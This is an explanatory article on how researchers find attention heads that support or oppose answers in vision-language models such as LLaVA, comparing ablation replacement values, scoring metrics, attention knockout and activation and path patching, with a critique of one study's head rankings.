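# Attention heads that help or hurt a prediction in vision-language models: how they are found, and whether objects, attributes and relationships share them

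## What an attention head adds to a multimodal model's answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Answering a question about an image, such as "Is there a dog in this picture?", is called visual question answering. Most current vision-language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has a few dozen attention heads, small units that work in parallel and copy information from some parts of the input to others. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in much of the research on this subject, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,024 heads take part in every answer. On any one question, some heads raise the probability of the right answer and others lower it.

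### From tokens to logits

A transformer works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts that token's residual stream. The residual stream is a running vector that each later component reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked out this view on very small language models. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing of its own.

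In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network with a nonlinear function in the middle, then processes each position separately.

A head computes its output at position *i* in three steps. It multiplies the vector at every position *j* it can see by a value matrix, which gives a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It adds these short vectors together, each weighted by how strongly position *i* attends to position *j*. Then it multiplies the sum by an output matrix, which brings it back to the full width of the residual stream. As a formula, close to the one that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give:

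$$o_i^{h} = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j W_V^{h}\Big) W_O^{h}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual vector that enters the layer at position *j*, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the value and output matrices of head *h*, and $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight. The head computes its weights by comparing a "query" vector from position *i* with a "key" vector from each position *j*. A softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

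Code usually does the last step for all heads in a layer at once, by concatenating their short vectors and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's vector by its own slice of this matrix and adding the results gives exactly the same numbers. The output of an attention layer is therefore the sum of its heads' outputs. Changing one head does not change the other heads in the same layer.

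The model reads its answer off the last position in the sequence. It multiplies the final residual vector there by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(w) = \Big(x_n^{0} + \sum_{\text{heads}} o_n^{h} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_n\Big) \cdot u_w$$

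where *n* is the last position, $x_n^0$ is the vector the token started with, $m_n$ is the output of an MLP block, and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for word *w*. The term $o_n^h \cdot u_w$ is what head *h* itself adds to the logit of *w*. Researchers call it direct logit attribution, and it remains a standard tool; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it in the same form for a single layer or head.

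Two details affect how to read such numbers. Transformers rescale the final vector before the readout by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the sum is exact only if one holds that factor at its original value, as *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does. Logits also have no absolute zero, since adding 3 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* therefore subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary. The other common solution is to use only the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, such as "yes" minus "no".

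### How the image enters

LLaVA treats an image as a run of extra tokens. A separate image encoder cuts the image into fixed-size patches and computes a vector for each one. A projection then maps these vectors into the space of the word vectors, and the model places them in the sequence ahead of the text. Each image produces hundreds of these tokens. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* that, unlike words, image tokens have no explicit meaning that a researcher could look up. The language model then processes image and text tokens in the same way. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues note in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* that attention is the only module in such a model that lets one position influence another. Any information about the image at the last position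 therefore got there through attention heads, which is the main reason for studying them. In LLaVA these are ordinary self-attention heads, whose queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence.

BLIP, an older model, feeds the image into its text encoder through additional cross-attention layers instead of placing it in the text sequence. In these layers, the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values come from the image. The formula for a head's output still holds, with image vectors in place of $x_j$. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) examine cross-attention heads in BLIP and self-attention heads in LLaVA because these are where each model combines image and text. They criticize earlier work on BLIP for concentrating on MLP layers in the decoder, outside the encoder where the two inputs are combined.

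InstructBLIP has elements of both designs. A cross-attention module extracts features from the image, and the language model then receives these features together with the text. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, chose LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B to cover both families of design. But they analyze attention in the language model, and the heads they list for InstructBLIP go up to L31.H19 (head 19 in layer 31, counting from zero), as expected for a language model with 32 layers. So they seem to compare self-attention heads in both models, even though the models prepare the image differently.

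### Direct and indirect effects

Direct logit attribution misses part of what a head does, because later layers read the head's output as well. In a model with a single head and a single MLP block after it, the logits are

$$o\,W_U + \text{MLP}(o + x)\,W_U + x\,W_U$$

with $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. The head's output *o* appears twice, once on its way straight to the logits and once as input to the MLP block. In a model with 32 layers the number of such routes is enormous.

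McGrath and colleagues borrow definitions from the theory of causation for three effects of replacing a head's output with another value. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when everything downstream recomputes. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component keeps its original output. The *indirect effect* is the change when the head keeps its original output and the later components take the values they would have had after the replacement. With the scale factor fixed, the direct and indirect effects on a logit add up to the total, because the readout is linear. To measure the direct effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adds the replacement.

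A head can directly affect the answer only through what it writes at the last position. If it writes at the position of the word "dog" in the question, at least one later head has to carry the result to the last position.

The two effects can work in opposite directions. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct word. Replacing the head's output lowers that logit by only 0.2, so later components must have made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it on a larger scale in a language model with 7 billion parameters, where a layer's direct effect was a poor guide to its total effect in all but the late layers. They studied whole layers and only text, so their result doesn't show how large self-repair is for single heads in a vision-language model, but it is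 a good reason to keep direct and total effects separate.

For a yes/no question such as "Is the shirt blue?", a head that copies "blue" from the image to the last position would directly raise the logit of "blue", which is not an acceptable answer. Some later component has to turn it into a "yes". Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern in LLaVA. They decoded the outputs of successive layers into words while the model answered a question about an action. The outputs of the most important attention layers decoded to cues such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while those of the MLP layers decoded to "yes" or "no". This is a case study of whole layers, and decoding intermediate outputs is a rough method, but it suggests that a head can matter a great deal to a yes/no question with hardly any direct effect on the answer.

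### Supporting and opposing heads

A supporting head is one whose removal lowers the score of the right answer, and an opposing head is one whose removal raises it. Removing a head means replacing its output with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues call these positive and negative heads, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer. They use questions the model gets right to find positive heads and questions it gets wrong to find negative heads, and keep the top ten of each.

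In a toy example, a model can answer only "yes" or "no" to the question "Is there a dog?", and the picture contains a dog. The example ignores indirect effects. Everything in the model other than two heads, A and B, contributes 0.5 to each logit. Head A adds 2.0 to "yes" and nothing to "no". Head B subtracts 0.5 from "yes" and adds 0.5 to "no". The logits are then 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.0 for "no". With two candidates, the probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between the logits. Here the difference is 1.0, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73.

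| Case | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" | Difference | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Zero in place of head A | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Zero in place of head B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Head B's average output in place of its actual one | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

Suppose the correct answer is "yes". If the model answers incorrectly without head A and becomes more confident in "yes" without head B, then A supports that answer and B opposes it. The effects in a real model are much smaller. When Kim and colleagues blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference.

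A counts as the supporting head only because the right answer is "yes". If the picture had no dog in it, the right answer would be "no", and the same outputs would make A the opposing head and B the supporting one. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a real head that behaves like this, in a transformer that places digits in a grid. The head lowers the logits of digits already in a column and raises those of digits still missing from it, so whether it supports or opposes depends on the digit in question.

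The sign of a head's effect can also change with the metric. If head B instead adds 0.5 to "yes" and 1.5 to "no", the logit difference and the probability are the same as before. Removing B still raises the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.88, but it lowers the logit of "yes" from 3.0 to 2.5. A researcher who tracks only that logit would classify B as a supporting head. The relative sizes of effects can also depend on the metric, even when the signs agree. In the table, removing A changes the logit difference twice as much as removing B, but changes the probability three times as much.

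Whether a head helps or hurts also depends on the value that replaces its output. The last row of the table uses the original head B and assumes that, averaged over many other questions, it subtracts 1.0 from "yes" and adds 1.0 to "no". On this image, B still pushes toward "no", but less than it usually does. It therefore opposes the right answer when compared with zero and supports it when compared with its own average. Both results are correct, but they use different baselines. Wang and colleagues use a third replacement value, the average of the remaining heads in the same layer.

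Whether a head is classed as positive or negative can depend even on the choice of questions. In InstructBLIP, head L11.H26 is on both the positive and negative lists that Wang and colleagues give for questions about colour. It can be on both because one list comes from questions the model answered correctly and the other from questions it got wrong.

### Objects, attributes and relationships

Questions about images ask for different kinds of thing, and an obvious thought is that different heads might serve them. Wang and colleagues divide their questions into three semantic categories:

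- **Objects:** "Is there a dog in this picture?"
- **Attributes:** "Is the shirt blue?"
- **Relationships:** "Is the man right of the horse?"

Wang and colleagues took 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA, a large public collection of questions about photographs. Of these, 4,902 are about objects (animals, vehicles and indoor items), 2,800 are about attributes (colour and material), and 4,945 are about relationships (spatial position and actions, as in "Is the woman holding the skis?"). They left out questions with three or more entities or complicated grammar. Each subset has about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so a head that pushed toward "yes" regardless of the picture would support the right answer on about half of the questions and oppose it on the rest.

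Wang and colleagues' central claim is that supporting heads are mostly particular to one category, while opposing heads recur across objects, attributes and relationships. The uniform questions make the categories easy to compare, but in the printed examples the categories differ in wording as well as in what the model has to find in the image. Every object question begins "Is there a", and no attribute or relationship question does, so a head that responds to that phrase could look like a head for objects.

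## Removing one head and measuring the change

Wang and colleagues base their claim about shared and separate heads on a pair of ranked lists for each kind of question. They make the lists by removing heads one at a time, a method called ablation. The researcher has to choose what value replaces a head's output and how to measure the change, and either choice can change the head's rank and whether it appears to help or hurt the prediction.

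### One head at a time

For a single head, the experiment has six steps:

1. Choose questions with a known right answer, preferably one token long, so that a single number describes how strongly the model favours it. Wang and colleagues tell the model to answer "yes" or "no". Kim and colleagues ask for the main object in the image in a single word.
2. Run the model on each question and record the score of the right answer.
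3. Run it again up to the head under study, and put the replacement value where the head's output would go.
4. Let all later layers recompute, and record the new score of the right answer.
5. Subtract the old score from the new one.
6. Average the differences over all questions.

The researcher then moves on to the next head. Testing each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads on all 12,647 of Wang and colleagues' questions would take about 13 million runs.

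Because the later layers recompute, the result is a total effect, which self-repair can make smaller.

These steps leave a lot open. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- the unit to remove, such as a head or a single neuron
- whether to change the unit's output for all later components or only for one of them
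- the replacement value
- the token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the components under study or all the others

A comparison of seven earlier studies of text models found that no two made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues replace a head's whole output at every token position in a normal run, so their scores include what the head does at the image and question positions as well as at the last position.

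### What to put in the head's place

Four replacement values are common. In the table, *q* is an input (an image with a question), $z^h(q)$ is the short vector that head *h* computes before the output matrix is applied, and *D* is a dataset of inputs.

| Replacement | Value in place of $z^h(q)$ | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the head writes, including any part that never varies |
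| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{q' \sim D}\,[z^h(q')]$ | Whatever varies between the inputs in *D* |
| Resampling | $z^h(q')$ for a random $q'$ from *D* | The same, but it brings in details of $q'$ |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\, L\big(M(q,a),\, M(q)\big)$ | Everything specific to the input, with as little disturbance as possible |

In the last row, $M(q)$ is the model's normal output, $M(q,a)$ is its output with the head replaced by the constant vector *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are.

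The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for a model's internal values. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers will have adapted to that vector during training. Replacing it with zero may then change the answer, even though the vector carried no information about the question.

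The mean avoids this problem because it keeps whatever is constant across the dataset, as Miller and colleagues note. But the result then depends on which dataset is averaged. Suppose a head does the same useful thing for every question about objects and nothing for other questions. A mean over object questions alone would preserve that contribution, so the head would look unimportant for objects. A mean over questions about objects, attributes and relationships would remove most of it, so a comparison between categories needs a mean over all of them.

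Resampling has a different drawback because it can add misleading information. If the other image shows a cat, the head's output may now indicate a cat. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the head carried about the input. Spoofing can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or give the model contradictory information of a kind that never occurred in training. A measure of a head's importance should include only the effect of deletion.

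Optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that changes the model's output least on average. Gradient descent finds this constant, starting from the head's mean output. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage by this measure, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average change over a mixture can't be smaller than the change from the best constant.

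Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early text model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They measured the loss from removing each attention head and MLP block. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of that under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. They attribute the rest to spoofing. If they are right, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect in this experiment came from inserting the zero rather than from removing the component's information.

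The ranking of the components also changed with the ablation method. As a reference, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation, where 1 would mean an identical order. The reference is an imperfect measure of each component's importance, and Li and Janson warn that it can leak information about the input, but the methods clearly rank the components differently.

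The score from optimal ablation doesn't distinguish supporting heads from opposing ones, because the method's loss compares the changed model with the original model, not with the right answer. Any change counts as damage, even one that improves the prediction, so the score is never negative. A researcher could still use $a^*$ as the replacement and record the score of the right answer separately.

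### Cutting a head off from the image

All of these methods remove everything a head does. Attention knockout removes only the connection between chosen tokens. To stop a head from reading the image, a researcher adds minus infinity to its attention scores for all image tokens before the softmax. With *I* for the set of image tokens, the new attention weights are

$$a'_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j \in I, \qquad a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k \notin I} a_{ik}} \ \text{ for } j \notin I$$

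Knockout removes the image from a head's input, but it also amplifies whatever the head was copying from the text. The attention weights must still sum to one, so the head now attends more strongly to the text. If it gave 60% of its attention to the image, every text token's weight grows by a factor of 2.5.

Kim and colleagues avoid plain knockout because zero is arbitrary here too and could push the head outside its normal range. They replace the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 photographs, so the head still attends to something like an average image. They scale the results so that 1 is the normal logit and 0 is the logit with the image blocked in every head. They find that single heads rarely account for more than 5% of the gap between these two logits.

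Knockout and full removal can give very different results for the same heads. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) masked the image for whole sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B while it answered multiple-choice questions about a photograph. They measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph to cancel any damage that had nothing to do with the picture. The difference was about 0.125 for their most effective sets of 100 heads, and at most 0.025 for sets they built to cause general damage, such as heads that mostly attend to text, entire layers or hundreds of random heads. But when they masked the text for the general-damage sets, the probability of the right answer to a question solvable from text alone fell by between 0.23 and 0.78.

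So heads can be essential to an answer even when image knockout has little effect on it. These were large sets, and single heads will have much smaller effects. The same distinction still applies to Wang and colleagues' lists, because they remove the whole head. A head on the list for objects may be important because it processes the question, not because it locates the object in the image.

### The average of the other heads

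Wang and colleagues use none of these replacement values. Their equation 5 replaces the output of head *h* with the average output of the other heads in its layer, on the same input:

$$\tilde{z}^{h}(q) = \frac{1}{H-1} \sum_{h' \neq h} z^{h'}(q)$$

*H* is the number of heads in the layer, so in LLaVA-1.5-7B this is an average over 31 heads. Their equation 6 defines the effect as the change in the probability of the right answer *y*:

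$$\Delta p^{h}(q) = p\big(y \mid q;\, \tilde{z}^{h}\big) - p\big(y \mid q\big)$$

A supporting head therefore has a negative value. Wang and colleagues argue that the replacement preserves the layer's overall structure while hiding what head *h* contributes. The replacement also needs no second image and no averages collected in advance.

This replacement may not be neutral for head *h*. Equation 5 averages the vectors of 31 other heads and sends the result through head *h*'s slice of the output matrix, but each of those vectors belongs with its own head's slice. Nothing in training gives the first number in one head's vector the same meaning as the first number in another's. This argument comes from the algebra of an attention layer, not from a published test.

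Equation 5 can give a head's effect the wrong sign, as in a layer with only two heads that each output a single number. Head *h* outputs 1, and its slice adds 1.0 to the logit of "yes" for each unit. Head *k* outputs 3, and its slice adds 0.1 for each unit. So *h* contributes 1.0 to "yes" and *k* contributes 0.3. Replacing the output of *h* with zero lowers the logit by 1.0, which matches its contribution. Under equation 5, the 3 from head *k* goes through the slice of head *h* and contributes 3.0 instead of 1.0. The logit rises by 2.0, so *h* looks like an opposing head if the right answer is "yes".

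Now suppose that training had produced head *k* with both signs reversed, so that it outputs −3 and its slice adds −0.1 for each unit. It still contributes 0.3, and the model gives the same answer to every question. But the replacement for *h* is now −3, so the logit of "yes" falls by 4.0 and *h* looks like a strong supporting head, even though *h* itself has not changed.

The same holds for real heads. One can multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix *R* and its output slice by $R^{-1}$ without changing anything the model does:

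$$\big(x_j W_V^{k} R\big)\big(R^{-1} W_O^{k}\big) = x_j W_V^{k} W_O^{k}$$

Unlike zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation, Equation 5 gives effects that vary with *R*, so its scores depend partly on the arbitrary coordinates in which training stored the other heads.

How much this matters in LLaVA has to be measured. If the 31 vectors have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and their average is about $1/\sqrt{31}$ (18%) of the length of a typical one. Equation 5 would then be much like zero ablation with some noise. If a few heads have much larger outputs than the rest, the average will be larger and the results harder to predict.

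The replacement also depends on the input, because the other heads have processed the same image and question. Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input and partial if it can depend on it, so equation 5 is a partial ablation. Some information about the image and question may still get through in scrambled form.

The published lists repeat certain head numbers unusually often, which makes a check more pressing. Head numbers are only labels. Reordering the heads in any layer, along with their matrices, would not change the model, so head 11 in one layer has no special connection with head 11 in another. Yet heads numbered 11 fill 44 of the 140 places on Wang and colleagues' lists for LLaVA, where an even spread would give four or five. Some of these are repeats, such as L31.H11, which is on all seven negative lists, but they still come from 12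 different layers. In InstructBLIP, heads numbered 30 fill 24 of 139 places.

One possible cause is a coding error. If the code split the layer's output after the output matrix instead of before it, "head 11" would be the same block of residual-stream coordinates in every layer, not a head. The lists are not enough to tell whether this happened, but inspecting the released code could show it.

### Probability, logit and logit difference

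After the replacement, the researcher measures how much the answer changed. The main options are the probability of the right answer, its logit, and the difference between its logit and the wrong answer's. With two possible answers and a logit difference *d*, the probability of the right one is $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. A small change in *d* changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is 0.25 times at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 times at 0.99.

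The table shows what happens when removing a head lowers the logit difference by exactly 1.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | −1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.768 | −13.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.269 | −23.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | −6.1 |

The head shifts the logit difference by the same amount in every row, but its effect on the probability is almost 14 times as large at 0.50 as at 0.99. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which adding 2 to a logit raises a probability by either 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so a head can easily shift a logit difference by a fixed amount but can't easily do the same to a probability.

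This matters even more when the researcher averages over questions. In an invented example with three heads and two questions, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the first question and 0.50 on the second.

| Head removed | Change in logit difference, first question | Change in logit difference, second question | Average change in logit difference | Average change in probability (points) |
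|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −7.9 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −11.6 |
| E | −3 | +1 | −1.0 | +3.6 |

Head C is the most important supporting head by logit difference and D is the least important, but D ranks above C by probability. Head E is a supporting head by one measure and an opposing head by the other, even though the questions, model and replacement value are the same.

Wang and colleagues rank heads by the change in probability, so the questions on which the model is least certain count most. This could also affect comparisons between kinds of question. LLaVA answers 96% of their questions about animals correctly but only 78% of those about spatial position. If it is also more confident about animals, which its accuracy suggests but doesn't prove, a head with the same effect on the logits will get a smaller score for animals than for spatial position. For whole layers,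 Wang and colleagues use the logit of the right answer instead, so their results for layers and heads aren't on the same scale.

The probability of "yes" could also fall because removing a head makes the model more likely to begin with some other word, even if it still prefers "yes" to "no" as strongly as before. A head that only makes the model stick to the requested format would then seem to support the right answer on every question. Measuring the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" excludes such heads. Kadir and Sonntag address the same problem by rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters so that they sum to one.

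Measuring only a single logit can give a head's effect the wrong sign, as with head B in the earlier toy example. Accuracy is too coarse for single heads because it changes only when an answer flips. On a yes/no question, a drop in the correct answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves accuracy unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures when searching for components that matter, and accuracy when confirming a result about many components.

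The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right answer gains and when the wrong answer loses. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. They warn especially about cases where the model starts out favouring the wrong answer. Any damage that makes it less sure of everything will then look like an improvement. The same can happen with probability on questions the model gets wrong.

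### Heads that change rank or sign

These problems also occur in real models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared measures on the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from a run on the original sentence into a run on a corrupted one. Earlier work had found that two heads, L10.H7 and L11.H10, clearly hurt performance on this task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both heads using the logit difference but missed L11.H10 using probability.

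Probability can miss a head that lowers the right name's probability, because a probability can't go below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. L11.H10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When Zhang and Nanda used a stronger corruption, which left the right name with a probability of 0.0005, probability missed both heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

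In ordinary ablation, removing an opposing head raises the probability of the right answer, but if that probability is already 0.99, it can rise by at most 0.01. Wang and colleagues look for opposing heads on questions that the model answered incorrectly, which leaves more room for a rise.

Zhang and Nanda also found a head whose measured effect changed sign depending on how they corrupted the input. One method replaced a name with another, and the other added random noise to the name's vector. Earlier evidence indicated that this head, L0.H10, helps with the task by detecting that a name occurs twice. It appeared to hurt performance when they added noise, most clearly when they measured probability, but not when they swapped names. The noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect this happened because a head in the first layer reads the noisy vector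 directly. The noise changed an input rather than a head's output, but any replacement that takes a model outside its normal range carries a similar risk.

Miller and colleagues reach a related conclusion about circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. They found that apparently minor changes to the ablation method greatly changed how well previously identified circuits seemed to explain a model's behaviour. In their view, the published scores for these circuits partly reflect the researchers' choices.

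All of these measurements come from text models. In vision-language models, Kadir and Sonntag varied how they selected heads but kept the masking method and the measure fixed, so their experiments don't show how a different replacement value or measure would affect a head's rank. A fairly direct test of Wang and colleagues' lists would be to repeat the ablations on the same questions, using each head's mean over all three categories as the replacement value, and record both the probability and the logit difference. Recording the second measure would take almost no extra computation, because both come from the same runs. If a head kept its place and its sign throughout, its position on the list would be much harder to attribute to equation 5 or to the use of probability.

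## Swapping a head's output between an original and an edited image

Ablation can show that a prediction depends on a head, but not which part of the image the head's output depends on. If removing a head lowers the model's confidence that a shirt is blue, the head may have detected the colour, located the shirt or processed a word in the question. Activation patching can narrow this down. It copies the head's output from a run on one image into a run on another that differs in only one respect, such as the colour of the shirt. Because the question is also the same in both runs, the swap can change the prediction only if the head's output depends on the shirt's colour.

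### Restoring and inserting

The standard experiment has three kinds of run, which Zhang and Nanda describe for text:

1. Run the model on the original image and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the altered image and record the score of the original image's right answer.
3. Run it on the altered image again, but put one head's stored output in place of its new one. Let all later layers recompute, and record the score again.

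The head's effect is the score from step 3 minus the score from step 2. The researcher repeats step 3 for every head. The experiment also works in the other direction, with a head's output from the altered image inserted into a run on the original. Let *q* be the original image with its question, $\tilde q$ the altered image with the same question, and *S* the score of the original's right answer. Writing the source of head *h*'s output after the semicolon, the two effects are

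$$\text{restoring: } S\big(\tilde q;\, z^h(q)\big) - S(\tilde q) \qquad\qquad \text{inserting: } S\big(q;\, z^h(\tilde q)\big) - S(q)$$

Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring "denoising" and inserting "noising", even when the alteration involves no noise. Restoring tests whether one head's original output is enough to bring the answer back, while inserting tests whether that output is necessary when everything else is intact. Ablation is similar to inserting, since it also damages one head in an otherwise normal run.

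The two directions can give different results for the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with AND and OR gates. In the table, heads A and B both respond to the change in the image, and the score is 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 otherwise.

| Swap | The answer needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A's output in the altered run | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
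| Insert A's altered output in the original run | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

A question such as "Is the man right of the horse?" might need one head for the man's position and another for the horse's. If an edit makes the man and the horse trade places, restoring only one of these heads leaves the model with an impossible or wrong arrangement, so restoring finds neither head and inserting finds both. If two heads both copy "dog" to the last position, inserting finds neither because the other head still does the job. (A diagram caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, pairs the gates with the directions the other way round, but the table shows that this can't be right.)

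Ablation can miss redundant supporting heads, and restoring a head's output can miss heads that work only in combination. The two methods could therefore give different lists of supporting heads for the same model and questions, even if both were applied correctly.

Swapping in either direction misses a head that writes the same output for both images. If a head subtracts 0.5 from the logit of "yes" whatever the picture, ablating it will show that it opposes the correct answer on every question whose answer is "yes", but swapping its output will have no effect.

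### The mediation fraction

A restoring effect means little unless we know how much the altered image hurt the answer, so researchers often divide the effect by the whole gap in the model's output between the two images. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, do this for single heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, a newer open model. They removed one object from each photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. They kept a pair only if the model found the object in the original but not in the altered version. Using 50 images, they then restored each head's original output at the prompt's token positions.

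Their score is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given answer. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is

$$P = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i)\Big)$$

where each token's probability assumes that the earlier tokens of the right answer are already in place. Perplexity works for longer answers such as the coordinates of a box around an object, for which Schaumlöffel and colleagues leave out brackets and other fixed symbols. For a one-token answer it is simply $1/p$. The mediation fraction of a head is

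$$MF = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}$$

where "src" (source) is the run on the original image, "base" is the run on the image without the object, and "patched" is the base run with the head's original output restored. A value of 1 means that the head alone closes the whole gap, 0 means that it contributes nothing, and a negative value means that restoring it makes the right answer less likely.

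Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 with the dog and 0.10 without it. The perplexities are 1.25 and 10. Restoring one head's original output raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, which lowers the perplexity to 5. The mediation fraction is (10 − 5) / (10 − 1.25) = 0.57. The table repeats this calculation for other results and also gives the share of the lost probability that the head restores.

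| Probability of "yes" after restoring the head | Perplexity | Mediation fraction | Share of lost probability restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | −1.14 | −0.07 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |

Perplexity changes fastest when the probability is low, so the first small increase in probability accounts for most of a head's mediation fraction. A fraction of 0.57 therefore doesn't mean that the head restores 57% of the lost probability. Perplexity also magnifies harm. With these numbers the fraction can't go above 1.03, but it has no lower limit, and one image with −1.14 cancels out two images with 0.57. Schaumlöffel and colleagues rank heads by their average fraction, so a head that helps on most images could still score negative. Plain probability has the opposite problem, since it barely shows harm when the right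 answer is already unlikely.

The fraction also becomes unstable when the gap is small. Schaumlöffel and colleagues scored whether an object is present with a yes/no question, because a single token decides the answer. But on images without the object, their models wrongly answered "yes" 56% to 70% of the time. They argue that this does no harm because the method compares two versions of the same image. These wrong answers could still distort the average. If the probability of "yes" is 0.80 with the object and 0.79 without it, a head that moves it from 0.79 to 0.78 gets a fraction of about −1.03, despite having hardly any effect. Their filter should have removed many of these cases, but they seem to have applied it with a different question, which asked for a list of all objects.

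Negative fractions are also hard to interpret because the restored output comes from one image and the rest of the run from another, so the two can clash. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that this explains many of the negative values in InternVL. Inserting would provide a check. If a head really opposes the right answer in the original image, replacing its output with the one from the altered image should make that answer more likely.

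### Patching connections, and estimating patches with gradients

Activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later components use its output. Suppose head A writes "dog" at a question token and head B, several layers later, carries it to the last position. Path patching tests this connection by changing A's output only where B reads it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can give B the input

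$$x_B' = x_B - o^A(q) + o^A(\tilde q)$$

and leave every other component's input from A unchanged. Here $x_B$ is B's normal input, and $o^A(q)$ and $o^A(\tilde q)$ are what A writes for the original and the altered image. B then recomputes its output, and so does everything after B. If the answer changes, the model uses the direct connection from A to B.

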